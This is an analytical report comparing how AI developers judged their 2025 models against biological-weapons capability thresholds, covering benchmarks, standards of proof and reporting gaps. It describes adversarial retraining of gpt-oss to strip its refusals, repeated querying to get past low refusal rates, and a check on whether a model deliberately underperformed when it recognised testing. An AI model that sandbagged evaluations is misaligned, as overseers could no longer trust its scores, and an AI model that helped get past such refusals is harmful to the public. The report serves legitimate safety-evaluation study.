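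Accumulated progress cannot easily explain why OpenAI now rated a model at o3's level High, and OpenAI did not say that it could. It wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp", much as it had described its models when it rated o3 below High, and that it was applying the High rating mainly to prepare for later, possibly more capable updates. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards early, but it would have applied equally to o3, since OpenAI already expected in April that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

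The ratings therefore differed mostly because OpenAI changed its standard of proof. In April, it rated a model on the cusp of High as below the threshold, but by August it was treating such a model as if it had crossed. Under the standard OpenAI used for GPT-5, o3 would have been High too. The new approach was closer to Anthropic's rule, although OpenAI's framework still did not require it. OpenAI has kept the High rating for later models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports the same rating for the model of that name.

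### Why gpt-oss was below High

Two days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI cleared gpt-oss, a model it could not withdraw if that verdict proved wrong. gpt-oss is open-weight, meaning OpenAI published its weights and anyone can run or modify it on their own computers. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or withdraw access. It also could not rely on monitoring conversations and banning users, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

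OpenAI therefore assessed gpt-oss both as it planned to release it and as an attacker could modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. OpenAI's researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training. They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions, and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts.

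The resulting model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other main biology tests. On SecureBio's written tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, though SecureBio judged it less reliable overall. It still fell short of the expert standard for finding errors in protocols, and it could not read images, which limits its use in a laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version was below High.

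OpenAI also considered what releasing gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models that attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk.

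METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal despite its limits. OpenAI cited gpt-oss's weakness at this kind of task as one reason it was not yet High. But OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High even though they also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

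The verdict on gpt-oss also depended heavily on the verdict on o3. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High because it was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below High. This made sense under the standard OpenAI had used in April. Under the one it used for GPT-5, being weaker than o3 would no longer have shown that a model was below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss might have been close enough to o3 to need a High rating as well.

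A High rating would have had much greater consequences for gpt-oss than for GPT-5. OpenAI had to monitor GPT-5's users and block some answers, but it probably could not have published gpt-oss's weights, because few safeguards still work once an attacker can retrain the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data might be an exception. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

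Wallace and colleagues warned that open models could also reach High gradually, through a series of releases each only slightly more capable than the last. They advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. In July, OpenAI had used similar reasoning to put ChatGPT agent under stronger safeguards. In August, it judged that gpt-oss added little risk and released the weights.

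## What did Google DeepMind and xAI conclude about their 2025 models?

In June 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical capability level (CCL) for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 1 August it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had set off an early-warning alert, had reached the CCL. By November the company had decided that Deep Think was below the CCL too, but it published almost nothing about how it decided. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, judged Grok 4 by how often the model answered dangerous questions, which is a weak measure of how much it could help an attacker.

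### How an early-warning alert works

Google DeepMind tests its strongest models at intervals, so a model below the CCL today could have a successor above it before the next round of tests. The alert threshold is meant to cover that gap. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, states that the company sets its alerts "significantly below" the CCLs. If a model stays under the alert, models developed before the next regular tests should be unlikely to reach the CCL.

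On the earlier scale of uplift, the CCL is at 100 and the alert is at 80. A model that scores 79 does not set off the alert, but a successor that gained 25 points before the next tests would pass both the alert and the CCL before the company had any warning. The system therefore depends on fairly steady progress. To guard against sudden jumps, Google DeepMind also runs the tests when it expects or sees exceptional gains, and it can lower the alert if the buffer looks too small.

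An alert requires the company to investigate and plan, but it does not trigger the duties that apply when a model reaches a CCL. Under the February version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that had reached a CCL could go on general release only after a governance body approved its safety case, a written argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. The framework set no deadline for the assessment that follows an alert.

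| Model | Date of report | Biological alert | Verdict on the CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Reached | More evaluation needed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after further study | November 2025 | – | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reached, under a reworded framework | Not reached |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the bottleneck test

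Google published its first safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan reported in Fortune that an AI governance expert called the document "meager" (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The June technical report was much fuller.

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced accurate and detailed technical information and could lower the barriers at several stages of some attacks. The model gave "incremental uplift" over an ordinary web search by gathering scattered procedures and filling in what they left out. Google still placed it below the CCL because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", meaning the difficult steps an attacker cannot skip. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0, could also produce much of the same information.

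The February CCL refers only to significant help that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties, and does not mention bottlenecks. A model might give that help without covering every stage.

A company's verdict can depend on how it measures a model's help, as a hypothetical attack shows. Suppose the attack has four bottlenecks and a novice has an independent 10% chance of getting through each, which makes the chance of getting through all four 1 in 10,000. A model that raised the chance to 90% at two of the bottlenecks, and did nothing for the other two, would raise the overall chance to 0.81%. That is 81 times higher, but the attack would still fail more than 99 times out of 100. Google's reasoning is consistent with treating the final chance of success as what matters most. A company that looked at the ratio, as Anthropic did in its planning trial, could call the same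 help substantial.

Outside testers reached a similar view of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a defined mission and used the model to build a plan within set limits of time and resources. The testers graded the plan for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate help with experiments, but its steps were too broad for an attacker to follow. The testers used an early version from May, not the one Google released.

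Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity critical capability level (CCL). In June, Google forecast that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the other CCLs.

### Deep Think sets off the alert

Six weeks later, that forecast was in doubt. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because it saw "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the new model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages of an attack to reach the alert. The company wrote that it needed "further study" to determine whether the model had reached the CCL.

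Elsewhere in the model card, Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CCL. Anthropic had taken the same position on Claude Opus 4 in May. This is a stronger statement than an alert, because under the framework a model can set off an alert while it is still clearly well short of the CCL.

Deep Think went on sale before Google DeepMind had formally decided whether the model had reached the CCL. The company made no formal precautionary designation, but it did much of what it would have had to do if the model had reached the CCL. It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use of the model, and wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Its protection of the model's weights already met the level it recommended for the CCL.

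The June forecast was not strictly wrong, because it covered the period before Google's next regular tests, and Google later decided that Deep Think was below the CCL after all. But the company went from "unlikely" to "cannot rule out" in 45 days because of a new way of reasoning within the same model family, and a buffer designed around steady progress gives little warning of such a change.

### What Google DeepMind published about Deep Think

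Google DeepMind first reports results on multiple-choice questions from three outside sources: an early, single-answer version of the VCT, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry sections of a test of weapons-related knowledge. It ran each set 100 times, reordering the answers each time, and reported the average. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set.

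A model that fails these tests probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a high score does not show that it has reached the CCL. When a model does well, as Deep Think did, the company needs other evidence.

Google then asked Deep Think open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, each about one step of a longer process. The questions ranged from beginner level to ones that would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Specialists judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and usable. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate. Some looked realistic in practice. But the specialists found that the model did not give consistent or complete help with every key bottleneck. Google had written almost exactly the same thing about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

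Google DeepMind named the red-teaming exercise, together with Deep Think's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside worked through chosen scenarios, looking at everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. The company then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

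The alert rested largely on 15 people's estimates. This is a defensible way to judge a danger that no benchmark measures directly, but the result is hard to reproduce because another group of experts might imagine a different attacker or start with a different estimate of the attacker's chance of succeeding unaided.

Nobody outside Google DeepMind could check the estimates either, because the company did not publish the experts' figures and withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. It did not state what result would trigger the alert, or what further result would show that the model had reached the CCL. The safety case was also internal. There are good reasons to keep attack scenarios secret, but they apply less clearly to a summary figure such as the average increase in an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic, by contrast, had published the scores from its planning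 trial and the threshold it compared them with.

Outside testing of Deep Think was unfinished when the model came out. Interim results showed that it had some specific and usable technical ability but made errors that only a user with expertise would notice. Google DeepMind had also run its own tests on a preliminary version with a slightly different prompt, but did not think this affected its assessment.

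### How the question closed

Google DeepMind published its conclusion about Deep Think in a November report on a different model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

The question remained publicly unresolved for between three and four months, though Google DeepMind may have finished its analysis sooner, since it gave no date for it. It did not describe the method or results, or say whether the experts who had seen substantial uplift in August had changed their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their precautionary designations of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent without determining whether either model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind did reach a final verdict, but it gave outsiders less information to judge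 that verdict than it had given them for the alert.

It is also uncertain which threshold the company applied. On 22 September, while the question was still publicly open, Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework, which changed how the CCL describes both the attacker and the harm. The November report mentions the updated framework only when it moves from Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the company judged Deep Think by the old wording. If it used the new wording, the changed threshold could have contributed to the verdict along with the extra study.

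In the report, Google DeepMind clarified one point about its standard of proof. It wrote that it allows a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies matching safeguards. This is close to Anthropic's 2025 rule and describes what Google DeepMind had already done with Deep Think.

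### Why did Gemini 3 Pro not set off the alert?

Gemini 3 Pro was at least as strong as Deep Think on the published biology benchmarks. Google DeepMind reported statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, including a notable one in the section on planning DNA cloning, and no significant change on the VCT. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biological alert threshold that Deep Think had reached.

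Google DeepMind's explanation is that it had changed what it was measuring. Its assessments under the September framework look more directly at the extra harm a model might cause in the real world, whereas earlier ones looked mainly at the model's abilities. The company called the new approach "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". On the invented scale, this is like raising the alert level from 80 to 90, so that a model at 85 would have set it off in August but a stronger model at 88 would not have set it off in November. The comparison is loose because the company changed the scale as well as the alert level.

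Its evidence had also changed, as red-teamers now compared the model's answers, stage by stage, with an answer prepared using only the internet. They found minimal uplift for people with low to medium resources in all four weapons domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time by summarising public information, but it left out details or put steps in the wrong order. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little that was not already on the web.

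An outside group that tested Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological scenarios found that it could save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and thought its answers were too incomplete to give significant uplift.

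Google DeepMind also had early results from a physical laboratory trial, which few of the 2025 determinations could draw on. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Novices attempted laboratory work from a biological threat scenario, some with AI models and others with only the internet. This tests something much closer to the CCL than a written quiz does. But the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, so the results apply only indirectly to Gemini 3 Pro, and the company's report discusses the value of the results without giving the numbers.

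A stronger model can fairly get a lower rating if better evidence shows that the earlier worry was exaggerated. But Google DeepMind changed the wording of the threshold, the method and the model between the two verdicts, so it is hard to tell which change led to the lower rating. It could have separated these effects by publishing a verdict on Deep Think under the new method or on Gemini 3 Pro under the old one, but the November report contains neither. Google DeepMind did keep safeguards against these weapons on Gemini 3 Pro despite the milder verdict.

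### A lower level for the Gemini 4 models

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" below the CCL for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the level for these weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. The company then has to apply safeguards and assess the remaining risk before releasing the model to outsiders. It needs a full safety case only at the CCL.

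A tracked level requires safeguards based on what a model can already do, however far it is from the CCL, whereas an alert only leads the company to check whether the model is close to the CCL. A model like Deep Think, which experts thought helped substantially with some but not all parts of an attack, might belong at a tracked level.

Under the new framework, Google DeepMind's response to an alert may also include changing the alert threshold, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. Google DeepMind presents this as a way to keep the safety buffer at the right size. It makes sense when an alert has gone off too early, since an alert that every model triggers soon stops being informative. But it also means that models that trigger no alert in consecutive years may have quite different levels of ability.

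Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model separately against the CCL and the tracked level for these weapons. It considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which would undermine any verdict based on low scores. The report also covers the safeguards, including how well they resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological harm.

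### xAI measured compliance

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. It published one on 20 August, alongside a new version of its safety framework, and there it treated Grok 4's biological knowledge as a reason for safeguards, including filters on questions about biological and chemical weapons. For six weeks, the public had the model but no published account of what xAI had concluded about it.

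xAI's threshold was unlike those of the other three companies. It set a limit on the "answer rate", the share of restricted questions that the model answers instead of refusing. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20. Grok 4 met this limit. xAI also tested what the model knew, and Grok 4 beat the human expert average on the VCT, but the company did not tie the release limit to that score.

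xAI's answer rate measures a model together with its safeguards, to test whether those safeguards work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead tried to find out what their models could do for an attacker without safeguards, and then decided what protection they needed. Suppose two models each face 200 restricted questions. The first gives poor answers to 12 and fails xAI's test, while the second gives expert instructions in response to 4 and passes. The second could be far more dangerous in the hands of anyone who got past its refusals, and xAI could bring the first within the limit by training it to refuse more often, without changing its underlying capabilities.

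Compliance is still worth measuring, because most people who misuse a model will have to get past its safeguards, and a company can count refusals far more easily than it can estimate a novice's chance of building a weapon. The other companies also test their safeguards, once they have decided that a model needs them. But a low answer rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. A model that answers 4% of restricted requests would meet xAI's limit, yet someone who asked the same question 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent. An attack would take many such answers, though. Google DeepMind made the related point that real progress towards a weapon with Deep Think would need many interactions, which gives the company more chances to notice.

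The measure also cannot cover stolen weights, since a thief could remove the refusals. The risk would then depend on the model's underlying knowledge, which a capability threshold is meant to assess.

For these reasons, Grok 4's pass is not the same kind of verdict as Gemini 2.5 Pro's "CCL not reached". Google concluded that its model lacked a dangerous ability, while xAI concluded that its model seldom shared any dangerous information it had. xAI's finding doesn't show whether Grok 4 is above, below or level with any of the other companies' biological thresholds. The capability scores that xAI published, but did not use to set its limit, are a better basis for comparing Grok 4 with those companies' models.

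## Did developers reach different verdicts on similarly capable models?

From late May to mid-July 2025, Claude Opus 4 was the only leading model whose developer treated it as over a biological threshold. OpenAI and Google offered o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro during the same period and treated them as below their own thresholds. Public test results do not show that Opus 4 was the most dangerous of the three. On the most relevant outside test, o3 scored at least as high as any Claude model from that summer with a published result. The table lists the main biological verdicts of 2025 by release date.

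| Model | Released in 2025 | Verdict | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | Below the CCL, no alert | Help did not cover the key bottlenecks consistently or completely |
| o3 | 16 April | Below High | "On the cusp" counted as below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Treated as over CBRN-3 | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | Below CBRN-3 | Same rule, but Anthropic judged it far enough below |
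| Grok 4 | 9 July | No verdict on capability | Had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Treated as High | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Undecided, then below the CCL by November | Google DeepMind could not rule it out at first |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | Below High | Generally weaker than o3, even after hostile retraining |
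| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | Treated as over CBRN-3 | Precaution carried over from Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | Treated as High | "On the cusp" now counted as over |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November | Below the CCL, no alert | Extra real-world harm, with a safety margin |

No developer claimed to have shown that its model was over the threshold in these cases. Developers treated Opus 4, Opus 4.1, ChatGPT agent, Deep Think and GPT-5 more strictly because they were unsure whether the models had crossed it. The companies mainly disagreed about how much doubt should be enough to require stricter treatment.

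### Were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 equally capable?

To compare models fairly, one outside party has to give them all the same test in the same way. In biology, the closest to this in early 2025 was the VCT, which has 322 questions. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

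o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. On questions matched to each virologist's field, o3 beat 94% of the virologists, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile. If the questions are treated as a random sample of virology problems, each model's score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The gap between the two models is therefore suggestive rather than conclusive.

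SecureBio's published comparison did not include Opus 4, which came out a month after the VCT paper. The newest Claude model it mentions is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%. Two indirect estimates of Opus 4's score differ. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public list of test scores, gives 43% for Opus 4.1, which Anthropic described as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. The same list gives 31% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did only slightly better than that model on the VCT. These figures suggest that Opus 4 would have scored somewhere between the low 30s and the low 40s, no better than o3, but they need some caution because TakeOverBench does not state who ran the Claude tests.

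*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* also just missed Opus 4, because it covered models released up to April 2025. It ran each model ten times on each test and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions.

General benchmarks are another possible comparison. Google DeepMind compiled these scores for its Deep Think model card, partly from public leaderboards:

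| Test | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 20.3% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.9% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| IMO 2025 (mathematical proofs) | 16.7% | 31.6% | 21.4% | 60.7% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within about two points of each other on every test except the IMO. Deep Think was well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Google DeepMind's decision to test it again in full. Grok 4 beat o3 on all four tests, yet it was the only model in the table of verdicts whose developer made no finding about its capability. Google DeepMind did not include any Claude models.

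These scores are a poor guide to danger, because a model can improve at mathematics and programming without becoming more useful in a virology laboratory. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed earlier models on benchmarks, but SecureBio had found it about as capable as o3 in biology.

### What later outside tests add

The best evidence that Opus 4 was ahead of its rivals came almost a year later, in April 2026, when SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on a test of standard molecular biology methods and 64.7% on a test covering a few groups of viruses that experts considered especially open to misuse. Opus 4 scored higher on both tests, counting only the questions it answered, whereas o3 had scored only 49.2% and 58.3% on them in OpenAI's GPT-5 report.

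But Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions on the first test and more than 90% on the second. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions and gets 27 right. It scores 60% on the questions it answered, but if it had answered all 100, its score could have been anywhere from 27% to 82%. The questions a model refuses may also be harder than the rest. Anthropic's precautions probably caused many of the refusals. If so, they made it harder for outsiders to check whether Opus 4 had needed them.

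Other outside comparisons measure behaviour as well as ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models from several companies on six tests of high-risk behaviour, including a "refusal set" from the VCT. A model could do well on such a test by refusing dangerous questions it knows how to answer.

By 2026 the leading models had moved further past the experts. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than any of the virologists who took it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model. SecureBio also tested models as agents, and its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores for programming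 a laboratory robot, and Claude Opus 4.6 got one for designing DNA fragments.

SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results for models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings, along with a combined index of biological capability. Such a comparison would have been very useful in May 2025, when governments had tested models from several companies but had published little that outsiders could use to compare them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on testing since November 2023 and finds that AI systems are rapidly passing expert baselines. But the institute did not name the five models whose results it published in May 2024.

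Even a perfect ranking would not show which models were over a threshold. SecureBio points out that the VCT does not measure hazard itself, since it covers standard methods that researchers use every day and leaves out the most dangerous material. Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before any of these companies treated a model as over its biological threshold, so a score above the expert average was not enough for them. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

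### One virology test in three formats

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used the VCT or an early version of it, but the results in their system cards are not directly comparable because the companies ran the test differently.

| Company | Questions | What the model had to do | Human average given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | VCT | Select every correct answer and no incorrect ones | 22.1% |
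| OpenAI | 350 questions from an early version | Select one answer | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | An early version | Select one answer | None |

Anthropic's format is much harder. Suppose a question has five statements, two of them true. Someone who has to choose one true statement has a 40% chance of guessing correctly. Someone who has to mark each statement as true or false faces 32 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Partial knowledge also helps less. A person who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time.

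o3's results show how much this matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that o3 scored 59% in OpenAI's format and 44% in the one SecureBio recommends. By OpenAI's figures, o3 was about one and a half times as good as the average human. By SecureBio's, it was twice as good as the average expert. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the early version was not quite the same as the final one.

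The format can change whether a model scores above or below the human average. GPT-4o beat the 40% human average in OpenAI's format, but TakeOverBench lists it at 19% on the VCT, below the expert average of 22.1%.

OpenAI's easier format can also hide progress. In that format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so OpenAI saw no sign of improvement from this test. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that models may already score about as high as they can in the easier format. OpenAI had other evidence when it judged o3 to be below High.

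Google DeepMind's scores are the hardest to interpret because the company gave no human average. Reed and colleagues added one to a chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, but they acknowledge in the caption that their only figure for this test came from experts who took a harder version than the model did.

Most of the gap between Anthropic's 22.1% virologist baseline and OpenAI's 40% probably comes from the answer format rather than from differences in the virologists' ability. Comparing o3 with Opus 4 on this test would require the same questions, format and prompts, and neither company published results that allow this.

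### What the companies' reports left out

The VCT is one example of a wider problem with system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers following the standard would report, for example, how many questions a test contains, who graded the answers, how people performed, and which results would show that a model does or does not have a dangerous ability.

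Reed and colleagues published a study that October applying the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For each benchmark in a report, they decided whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Two of them usually assessed each benchmark independently, then all three discussed the results and settled disagreements, by majority vote where necessary. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

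Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 at least partly for some test, including eight that a report met in full. None of the reports met the other seven. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and the results for individual tests were worse:

| Report | Best result for a single test, counting partly met criteria |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 applicable criteria |
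| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human baselines but no labelled confidence intervals. These gaps should be easy to close, since each company could copy what another already does.

The gaps common to all three reports are more serious for threshold determinations. None of the companies printed a sample question from its tests or fully described how it tried to get the best performance from its model. None specified what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a verdict. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Testing for consistency requires applying one company's standard to another company's model, and an outsider cannot do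 that without this information.

The STREAM standard grades how well a company reports its tests, so a poor score does not mean that the tests were bad or the verdict was wrong. It also covers only benchmarks, so Reed and colleagues did not grade Anthropic's planning trial or any company's expert red-teaming, although Anthropic relied heavily on both when it judged the Claude 4 models.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies' biological tests could show even if the companies reported them perfectly. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge.

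Ho and Berg found that models had saturated most public benchmarks, but they considered the VCT an exception. Anthropic had called the VCT saturated because its models beat the experts, but the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken. If so, Anthropic set aside the result that was most useful for comparing its models with o3.

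They also thought the VCT was more informative than the other two benchmarks. WMDP often resembles a science quiz. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests whether models can spot mistakes in published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Even a high score does not show whether a model could help with hands-on skills or with getting equipment and materials. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4.

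o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had high scores on the same kinds of benchmark, and Ho and Berg regarded the companies' thresholds as fairly similar in practice. If high scores and weak tests were a good reason to take precautions with Opus 4, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had at least a reason to explain why their models did not need them.

### The case that nobody had ruled out the danger

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the companies had not given this explanation. He recommended a related argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that models already on the market might have dangerous biological capabilities. Both objected that the published evidence did not show that o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was under a threshold, though neither writer claimed to have shown that either model was over one.

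Luca Righetti, who later worked on the STREAM standard, had earlier made a similar complaint about OpenAI's testing of o1-preview in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. A test can rule out a danger if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. Righetti did not find that OpenAI's results met those conditions.

Stein-Perlman found much the same with o3. OpenAI reported four biology tests. It acknowledged that o3 was approaching the ceiling of one, and Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the experts on the other three. He thought these results, if anything, suggested dangerous capability, and that OpenAI had not explained why it concluded otherwise.

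His description is a little too strong. o3 beat the average human on the virology questions, but even with web access it only just beat the median expert at finding errors in procedures, and it scored below the experts' consensus on that test and on tacit knowledge. A single expert is arguably the better comparison, though, because even one expert adviser would give a novice a lot of help. By that standard, o3 did not clearly fail any of the four tests.

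Stein-Perlman criticized Google DeepMind for publishing six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance or saying what would change its mind. Google's fuller technical report came out eight days later and described outside testers who had used the model to plan attacks. That answered some of the criticism, but Google still gave no human baseline for the multiple-choice tests and didn't say what result would have put the model over the CCL.

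Stein-Perlman also criticized Anthropic, noting that it kept describing Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

He also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. His clearest examples come from tests of AI research ability. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24 on part of the RE-Bench benchmark, where METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. If biology tests are anywhere near as sensitive to method, a small difference between two companies' scores is very weak evidence about how their models compare.

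The critics' strongest point is about a missing test. Anthropic's planning trial was the closest thing to a rule-out test in any of the three reports, and Ho and Berg found that no other company claimed to have run such a trial on its current models. They thought o4-mini, the smaller model released with o3, was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial.

Running the same trial on o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would have allowed a direct comparison with Anthropic's models. If either model's uplift had been close to Opus 4's 2.5, Anthropic's rule would have required ASL-3 for it too. An uplift close to Sonnet 4's 1.7 would have given the developer a better argument for clearing the model. However, the trial had serious weaknesses, and a low uplift would not have proved either model safe.

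### Do real differences or secret evidence explain the verdicts?

Opus 4 may, however, really have been more dangerous. The VCT consists of separate questions, whereas someone making a weapon would need help throughout a long project. A model could be slightly worse at answering virology questions but much better at keeping a complicated plan on track. Anthropic's outside testers described Opus 4 as qualitatively different from earlier models they had tried. Its results on SecureBio's molecular biology test also suggest greater capability, though its many refusals make them weak evidence.

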